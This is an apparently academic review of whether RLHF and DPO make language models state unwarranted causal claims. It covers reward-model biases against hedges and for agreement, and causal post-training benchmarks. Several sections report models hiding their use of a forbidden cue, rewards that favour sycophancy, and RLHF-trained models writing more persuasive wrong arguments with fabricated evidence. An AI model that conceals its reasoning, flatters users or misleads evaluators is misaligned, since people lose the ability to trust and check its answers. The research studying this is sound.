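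Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied a model's explanations of its own reasoning rather than of causes in the world. A judge can't check such explanations from the text. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to solve an algebra problem. The prompt included a "math book" with the solution but told the model not to use it. A reward model scored correct answers highly but gave lower scores to responses that admitted using the book. The best strategy was therefore to use the solution and not mention it. In the other task, the model was told not to rely on stereotypes about professions, then chose a pronoun for a sentence about, say, a toolmaker.

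Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer that the forbidden cue suggested, didn't mention the cue, and gave a different answer once they removed it. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs ranked by one of two reward models:

| Unfaithful explanations | Before DPO | DPO, smaller reward model | DPO, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
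| Pronouns | 14.1% | 9.8% | 25.0% |

The rate rose in three of the four cases and fell in one, so the effect depends on both the reward model and the task.

The researchers also gave the reward model the missing information. Whenever removing the cue changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the cue. With the larger reward model, this reduced unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task from 25.0% to 7.5%, but it made no clear difference in algebra (33.9% and 35.2%).

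Removing the cue is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it is easy because the researchers control the prompt. Raters can't run a similar test on the firms with AI agents while rating an answer, but a developer could tell them how the data were collected, for example whether the agents were assigned at random. That would often be enough to judge whether a causal claim is warranted.

### Do raters dislike hedged answers?

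Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined whether people prefer confident language. They searched four public datasets of preferred and rejected texts for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain".

Raters seemed to dislike hedges, but they didn't favour expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed certainty.

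That bias is small, but training to the optimum can magnify it. If "9% less often" means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, the reward gap is 0.18. With β at 0.1, a model that started at even odds would produce the plain version 86% of the time.

However, the raters may have disliked errors in the hedged texts rather than the hedges themselves. Zhou and colleagues also gave nine chat models multiple-choice questions and found that only 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of answers that expressed certainty. If the datasets follow the same pattern, raters who cared only about accuracy would reject hedged texts more often. Accuracy would then be a confounder, and the correlation between hedging and rejection wouldn't show a bias against uncertainty. Removing the confounder would require showing raters the same answer with and without the hedge.

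A small experiment by the same group did control the content. Twenty-five people saw difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a computer's reply, and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about 10% of the time when it began with a hedge. They relied on replies with plain openings such as "The answer is" as often as on those that expressed certainty, so they evidently read a plain statement as a confident one. But relying on an answer is different from preferring it, since someone might sensibly look up a hedged answer and still be glad of the warning.

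### Reward models penalise hedges

The evidence on reward models is stronger, because researchers can change the wording while keeping the rest of the answer the same. Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86.

If we read these rewards as Bradley–Terry scores, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means odds of about 360 to 1, or a preference of 99.7%. The raters' preference in the training datasets was much weaker. The comparison is rough, because the datasets contain all kinds of questions, including simple factual ones, such as naming a capital city, where a hedge adds little. Still, it suggests the reward model may exaggerate the raters' bias before any training of the language model begins.

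Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model and four newer ones on questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the answers. A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four possible answers in this order:

correct ≥ correct with hedge ≥ wrong with hedge ≥ wrong.

All five models scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, which breaks the last part of this rule. Hedging the correct answer also made them more likely to prefer a wrong one, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

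The group's correction works on the reward model's internal activity, a long list of numbers h from which the model computes the reward:

1. Record h for many answers with the hedge and for the same answers without it.
2. Subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging.
3. Before computing any reward, replace h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p.

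For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected activity is (0, 4). The penalty on hedges shrank in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, the models still scored plain answers higher on questions they could answer but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong, which is close to the desired behaviour.

A related test shows that the method can also remove useful information. The answers ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10 for two others. A half-strength correction avoided these falls.

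### A cautious answer without a hedge

A bias against hedges isn't the same as a bias towards causal claims, because an answer can be plain without being causal:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | AI agents cut meetings. | AI agents may have cut meetings. |
| Correlational | Firms with AI agents hold fewer meetings. | Firms with AI agents may hold fewer meetings. |

Zhou's and Fein's groups compared confident answers with hedged ones, the left and right columns of this table. The suspicion that raters and reward models favour causal claims concerns the difference between the top and bottom rows. A penalty on hedges gives no reason to expect a low reward for the bottom-left answer, which states a correlation with full confidence. If anything, the penalty would favour that answer over the hedged causal claim in the top right.

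But a fully cautious answer also warns that the figures can't establish a cause. That warning may be similar enough to "I'm not sure" to receive the same penalty. It also makes the answer longer, and reward models differ in how they treat length. Fein and colleagues found that the oldest of their five models favoured wordy answers to maths problems, while several newer ones penalised them. The net effect on a cautious causal answer is therefore hard to predict.

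The tests with hedges also used questions with a known right answer, where a plain correct reply is best. When the evidence is confounded, the right answer is to decline to name a cause. A reward model that penalises a needless hedge about a capital city may therefore not penalise a justified warning about confounding.

A direct test would compare two answers that are based on the same figures and differ only in whether they claim a cause. Raters and reward models would judge the pair twice, once told that the figures come from a randomised trial and once told that nobody controlled who got the treatment. A rater with sound judgement would prefer the causal answer in the first case and the cautious one in the second. A rater who simply likes causal stories would prefer the causal answer both times, and one who distrusts every causal claim would prefer the cautious answer both times.

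### Weight on wording that raters ignore

Raters may not need to like causal wording for a model to learn it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, studied what happens when raters judge only quality, but some other feature of the answers correlates with quality. Causal wording could be such a feature, since a well-researched answer often has more to say about causes than a lazy one. Their theorem states that DPO will generally reward the other feature as well, however much data it has. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

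- Changing the other feature alone would never change a rater's choice.
- The model scores an answer as a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- The reward gaps are small, so the Bradley–Terry curve is close to a straight line.

Let c be the difference in quality between the preferred and the rejected answer, and w the difference in wording. If E stands for the average over all pairs, the reward that training attaches to the wording is

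2 × (E[c²]E[w] − E[cw]E[c]) / (E[c²]E[w²] − E[cw]²).

In an invented set of pairs, one answer is always better, by 1 point in half of the pairs and by 3 points in the other half. In 80% of pairs of either kind, only the better answer uses causal wording, and in the other 20% only the worse one does. The raters ignore the wording. The table shows what the model learns from two groups of raters:

| Better answer chosen, 1-point lead | Better answer chosen, 3-point lead | Reward per point of quality | Reward for causal wording |
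|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 55% | 65% | 0.20 | 0 |

The raters in the first row notice which answer is better but not by how much. The model has to make its reward proportional to the difference in quality, so quality alone can't fit their choices. Wording is an equally reliable guide to the better answer whether the difference is small or large, so giving it some weight improves the fit. The model would then score a causal answer above a cautious one that was almost half a point better. The raters in the second row respond in proportion to the difference, so quality explains their choices completely and wording gets no reward.

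The second row is what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for small gaps. Raters who follow the formula, and whose idea of quality is a weighted sum of the model's features, are therefore an exception to the theorem. Moya and colleagues point out that their result doesn't require Bradley–Terry raters. In this setting it requires raters who depart from that model, or wording that helps predict their choices after accounting for quality. Real preference data probably meet at least one of these conditions, but error-free raters and a correlation alone aren't enough.

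More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the formula depends only on averages. The proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the other feature and randomly labels one answer in each pair as preferred. In the first row of the example, the reward for causal wording falls from 0.07 to 0.05 if a quarter of the pairs are ties, and to 0.03 if half are, while the reward for quality hardly changes.

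Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that had to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with quality in training.

| Accuracy | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

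The ties helped a lot when the correlation changed. Oddly, the second model did better with a reversed correlation than with none, though any remaining reliance on the irrelevant details should have made it do worse.

In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same reward. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with reward gap m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so it is about 300 times as large for a gap of 2 as for a gap of 0.1. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes another approach, which labels every tie against the favoured style instead of at random. This cancels the style's average lead among preferred answers but doesn't remove its correlation with quality.

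Labelling two answers as tied makes sense when they differ only in a feature that never matters, such as the size of a hotel lobby. Causal wording matters because it is right for results from a well-run trial but wrong for confounded data. Training on random labels would teach a model that causal and non-causal wording are equally good whatever the evidence. It would be better to train on pairs in which the preferred wording depends on how the data were produced.

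### Rewards for agreeing with the user

A causal claim can also earn a high reward because the user already believes it. If a manager asks, "Our AI agents have cut meetings, haven't they?", an answer of yes both makes a causal claim and agrees with the manager. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that correlate with raters' choices and that reward models exploit. According to Fein and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that preference models often favour answers that agree with the user over correct ones.

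Fein and colleagues checked whether this still holds for their five reward models. They kept only the questions that a model got right without help, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, one of the newer models favoured it 24% of the time and the oldest favoured it 63% of the time; the other three fell in between. The oldest model favoured correct suggestions only 60% of the time, so its agreement had little to do with whether the user was right.

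The correction that worked for hedges did not work for agreement. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with wrong users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, so a reward model still needs to account for it.

These were factual questions with a suggested answer, not causal claims made on weak evidence. But if the result carries over, raters who don't prefer causal explanations could still train a model to confirm its users' causal beliefs. They could equally train it to confirm a user's doubts about a cause, so this kind of bias can push a model either towards or away from causal claims.

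### When correcting one bias feeds another

Correcting a reward model for one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model from Fein's study, and reduced the reward by a fixed penalty for every token in the answer. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest level, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

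The reward model already scored confident answers higher, and a length penalty further discourages hedges because they add words. Warnings about confounders add more words than hedges do, so a length penalty might discourage them too, although the experiment didn't measure this.

The change is hard to detect in the usual tests because they score a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and the problem appears only in the new answers that a language model learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on corrections and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than shifted. If the penalty on hedges is corrected, a model might also learn to add "may" to its causal claims without mentioning any confounder.

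The same experiment also counts against a simple version of the fourth step, because it shows that a biased reward model doesn't necessarily produce a measurably overconfident language model. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model penalises hedges, yet without the length penalty, the language model's stated confidence and trivia accuracy were the same after 600 steps of RLHF as before. A longer run might have changed them, and a stated confidence level isn't the same as the wording of an answer.

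## Does post-training make causal errors more or less common?

A biased reward model doesn't necessarily produce a biased language model, so researchers have to compare the same model before and after each training stage. If a finished assistant makes more errors than its base model, either supervised fine-tuning or preference training could be responsible, so that comparison alone doesn't justify attributing the whole difference to RLHF.

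### Human approval and correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) started with models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so its comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. In a reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote short programs.

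They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with only two or three simple tests.

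Thirty-five readers and 10 programmers then judged 250 answers from each model without knowing which model had written them. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
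| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. The last row is the most informative because it covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The reading questions had two options, so both versions chose the same wrong answer. Only their arguments differed, and those written after RLHF convinced more people.

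As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and people accepted their wrong answers much less often than those of models trained on the other rewards. In the reading task, this was partly because the training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing. Many readers were unsure, which counted as not accepting the answer.

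Wen and colleagues' only evidence about causal errors comes from selected examples of the model's arguments, and they don't count the fallacies. After RLHF, the model could write a seemingly coherent argument that contained a subtle causal fallacy, while the earlier version's fallacies were more obvious and people often noticed them. Even if this pattern is general, it means that causal errors became harder to spot, not necessarily more common.

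Another of their examples shows how this could happen. Both versions generated arguments for the false claim that redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read, would give publishers more funds. In the earlier version's argument, publishers who stop charging readers can spend the money they would have made from subscriptions, although they would no longer receive that money. The argument from the version trained with RLHF included figures on how much open access would add to national economies, and a reader agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The figures don't measure publishers' income, so they would not support the answer even if they were genuine. Wen and colleagues class this example as fabricated evidence, but the earlier version's argument also contains a plain causal mistake, which the later one lacks because it doesn't explain how publishers would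 gain.

### Passages that were cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that bugs probably caused much of the effect. They found two main problems in the reading task:

- The reward model never saw the passage. It could judge whether an argument sounded plausible, but not whether the answer was right.
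- The language model saw only the start of the passage, because the code cut the text to under 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, which could answer over 90% of the questions from the full passages, 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer.

A model in this position can earn more reward by arguing better, but not by reading carefully. After Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

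They then corrected the setup for the general reward model. Both models saw the whole passage, the newer Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2, and the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. (An appendix to *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, gives 36% and 70% for the corrected run.)

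This shows that RLHF can make a model more accurate when the information is available. It does not show that the model's wrong answers became less persuasive, because nobody judged them. Suppose people accepted wrong answers as often as in the original study, 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would be

before: 51% × 46.7% = 24%

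after: 28% × 70.2% = 20%.

After the training, people would be misled slightly less often overall, but they would have more trouble recognising the remaining errors because each one would be much more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues also put the shortened passages back into the corrected setup. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the "reward hacking" had already disappeared. That conflicts with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for it. The change of model or the reasoning before the answer must also have mattered. Their definition is also narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall. It would exclude a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance, even though the problem reported in the original study was that approval rose and correctness did not.

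The programming result has had less scrutiny. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment, but they would be surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

The longer version of the critique includes a reply from Wen's group. They write that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories might have the same problem. They deliberately hid the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They still claim that the result illustrates unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as such. The critics respond that the original paper never mentions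 these choices. In the earlier research that inspired the design, the judges also lacked the full text, but they had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is persuasive for questions whose answers raters have no data to check, and for those the original experiment fairly illustrates what RLHF could do. But the experiment can't show how large the effect is in ordinary training, where raters can check many answers and a model can also earn rewards by being right.

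### A large change before preference training

Supervised fine-tuning may matter more than RLHF for at least one related weakness, susceptibility to misleading cues. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue could be a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact that points to a wrong option, or worked examples with wrong answers. A model "flips" when it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the suggested wrong option with it.

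They compared five base models with their post-trained assistant versions. Each model had seven to nine billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without written reasoning.

| Number of flips | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

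Four of the base models almost never followed the cues. Only correct answers can flip, so a base model could get a low count by answering few questions correctly. That doesn't explain OLMo's count, because 280 flips at a flip rate of 5.3% imply that it answered about 5,300 questions correctly without the cue.

OLMo's developers also published the versions between the base model and the finished assistant. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. This was the largest change between two published stages. Gupta and colleagues also looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates flips from resisted cues, much as Fein's group did for hedges. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this direction scored 0.755 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.759 in the finished model, so the later stages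 hardly changed how well it separated the two.

The result comes from one series of models and doesn't hold for Qwen, whose base model followed cues more often than the finished assistant did. Qwen's developers used earlier assistants to filter the base model's training text and write some of it, so the base model may have learned an assistant's habits before its own post-training began. Similarly, if the example answers for supervised fine-tuning come from an assistant that has had preference training, the preferences of that assistant's raters could influence the new model before anyone ranks the new model's answers.

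The base models may also have ignored the cues because they weren't used to conversations. Both versions received identical prompts, and a model that has never been trained to treat a user's message as a request may give little weight to a remark in it. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their cues are not instructions, but accept that post-training may have changed how models use context more generally. A model that pays more attention to its prompt will be easier to mislead with a false hint, but also easier to help with a true one.

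Earlier comparisons of models with and without post-training had mixed results. Itzhak and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found more cognitive bias after instruction tuning and RLHF. Tjuatja and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, found that models with RLHF were less sensitive to the changes in a question that bias people's survey answers. The effect of post-training therefore seems to depend on the bias, and there may be no single answer that covers all of them.

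These findings weaken the argument that RLHF causes models to make unwarranted causal claims. Base models can already commit the post hoc fallacy, and OLMo had become easy to sway before preference training began. If a manager suggests that AI agents have cut meetings, a model may agree because supervised fine-tuning taught it to follow such cues. RLHF could still worsen the problem, for instance by making the model's explanation more convincing, as the disputed reading experiment suggests.

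But none of these comparisons tests the claim directly. That would require giving the same model confounded figures before and after preference training, and counting how often it names a cause. The reading study measured whether people accept wrong answers about a text, and the cue study measured whether a hint changes an answer. (One of the hints is called "Post Hoc", but it shows the model an answer it supposedly gave earlier and has nothing to do with the fallacy.)

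### Training on causal answers that a program can check

Post-training can also use causal questions with known answers, so that the reward doesn't depend on what people find convincing. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) built CauGym, a collection of these questions, from randomly generated causal graphs with ten variables. As in CLadder, each question describes a graph in words and lists some probabilities. The model has to calculate an effect to four decimal places and answer "yes" or "no".

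The main test was CaLM, an older benchmark. The table gives scores on its seven tasks for OpenAI's o3 and for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before and after the most successful training.

| What the question asks | o3 | 14B, untrained | 14B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would the outcome change if everyone got the treatment instead of nobody? | 84% | 59% | 99% |
| What would the effect be with an intermediate step held at a fixed value? | 59% | 36% | 99% |
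| What difference did the treatment make to those who received it? | 30% | 21% | 90% |
| How much of the effect doesn't pass through the intermediate step? | 43% | 44% | 94% |
| How much of the effect does pass through it? | 72% | 21% | 93% |
| Given treatment and outcome, would the outcome have been absent without the treatment? | 45% | 1% | 93% |
| Given neither, would the treatment have produced the outcome? | 55% | 7% | 87% |
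| Average | 55.4% | 27.2% | 93.5% |

The researchers first gave the model a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, which they call a cold start. This raised its average from 27.2% to 51.0%. They then compared five ways to continue, each based on about 3,500 questions:

- Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 70.2%.
- DPO, with pairs of good and bad solutions, reached 52.4%. KTO, a related method that labels each solution as good or bad separately, reached 57.4%.
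- Two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which rewarded correct final answers in the right format, reached 92.1% and 93.5%.

DPO's poor result is weak evidence about the effect of human preferences, because no human ranked the solutions. The better solution in each pair followed a correct worked answer, and the worse one usually had a wrong answer, or else was wordy or skipped steps. The difference between DPO and reinforcement learning may come from training on the model's own attempts, but the methods also differed in other settings. For example, β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, was 0.1 for DPO, 0.001 for PPO and 0 for GRPO.

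Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format that the benchmark requires. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0.4% on the first task, while the untrained 14B model scored 59%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at comparing probabilities, and more likely gave its answers in a form that the exact-match scoring rejected.

An example that Chen and colleagues print raises a further doubt. Appearance is "high" in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion, and there is no confounder. For the cases with low congestion, the question asks whether a high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The calculation gives

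effect of switching to high congestion = 5.11% − 43.58% = −38.47 points,

so the answer should be "no". The answer key subtracts the other way round, gets +0.3847 and concludes "yes". If other questions of this type have the same mistake, a model that reasons correctly will lose marks until training teaches it the benchmark's convention. That might help to explain why o3 scored only 30% on this type and the trained model 90%.

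The new test sets give better evidence of what the models learned. One rephrases the questions, and another also leaves out the instruction that names the effect to calculate. A third contains only questions that require adjusting for a confounder, which rules out one of the shortcuts in CLadder. The last two add irrelevant facts or remove necessary ones. The table averages the results for the two reinforcement learning methods and, separately, those for DPO and KTO.

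| | Cold start only | DPO and KTO | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM | 51% | 55% | 70% | 93% |
| Rephrased | 47% | 49% | 62% | 86% |
| Instruction left out | 34% | 31% | 40% | 90% |
| Confounder to adjust for | 39% | 39% | 54% | 84% |
| Irrelevant facts added | 50% | 50% | 66% | 90% |
| Necessary facts removed | 52% | 56% | 54% | 82% |

Without the instruction, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning did only slightly better than the cold-start model, so it had apparently relied on being told which formula to use. The models trained with reinforcement learning could usually identify the right quantity themselves. They also scored 84% on questions with a confounder, which is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to correct a misleading correlation.

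The last row comes closest to measuring causal caution, because the correct response is to report that information is missing. However, the prompt explicitly offered this response and every question in the set was missing information, so a model that always gave this response would score 100%.

The causal test sets are all variants of CaLM, and Chen and colleagues copied CaLM's method to produce their training questions. Training made almost no difference on their only other benchmarks, three sets of mathematics problems. The study therefore shows that the gains transfer to new wording and missing instructions, but not whether they transfer to causal questions from a different source.

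### Training on causal simulators

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) tested transfer more widely. They had a language model write small computer programs that calculate each variable from its direct causes. The model added one variable at a time, and the program still had to run after each step. Running the finished program gives the answer to any intervention or counterfactual question about it.

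An invented program shows how this works. A drug raises the level of a blocker, which shrinks a tumour:

blocker = dose + patient's own level

tumour size = 10 − 2 × blocker

A patient took a dose of 1 and has a tumour of size 4. How large would it have been without the drug?

1. Work back to what isn't recorded. A tumour of size 4 means that the blocker is at 3, so the patient's own level is 2.
2. Set the dose to 0 and leave the patient's own level unchanged.
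3. Run the program forward. The blocker is now at 2, so the tumour would have been size 6.

An intervention question skips the first step because it supplies the patient's own level.

Astorga and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, answer questions about programs whose variables had nonsense names. They then fine-tuned it on the solutions that an automated check confirmed were correct. Training started with programs that had two variables and worked up to eight. This order gave better results than training on the same number of questions about only easy or only hard programs.

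| | Nonsense variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The scores are low partly because a model has to predict every variable in the program correctly. If it got each of ten variables right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only 43% of the time.

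The model was not trained on the medical programs, so its improvement on them from 18.3% to 31.1% is evidence of transfer. But this is only about half its improvement on nonsense variables, and Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger and newer model, did better on the medical programs without this training.

Training on code also helped the model with descriptions in ordinary language. On medical descriptions, a model trained on nonsense code did better than one trained on nonsense descriptions, and training on the code first and then the descriptions worked best. The model trained on code improved on outside problems based on school mathematics and three small probability networks. These problems are less familiar than the variants of CaLM, so the gains on them are stronger evidence that causal training can transfer.

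In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned about as much from programs it had written itself as from programs written by GPT-5, so developers may not need a stronger model or human raters to produce this kind of training material.

However, all of these questions include the complete causal model. They test whether a language model can work out the consequences of known causes, which is only part of causal inference. Someone who asks whether AI agents have reduced meetings doesn't have a program that describes how the firm works. A language model could get every tumour calculation right and still assume that the agents caused a drop in meetings.

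The scoring may even discourage caution. When several values of an unrecorded variable fit the observations but lead to different counterfactual outcomes, Astorga and colleagues accept any of those outcomes as correct. A model trained on the simulators therefore earns full credit for stating one possible outcome as the answer, and training gives it no incentive to say that the evidence is inconclusive. Corr2Cause, by contrast, requires a claim to hold in every graph that fits the evidence.
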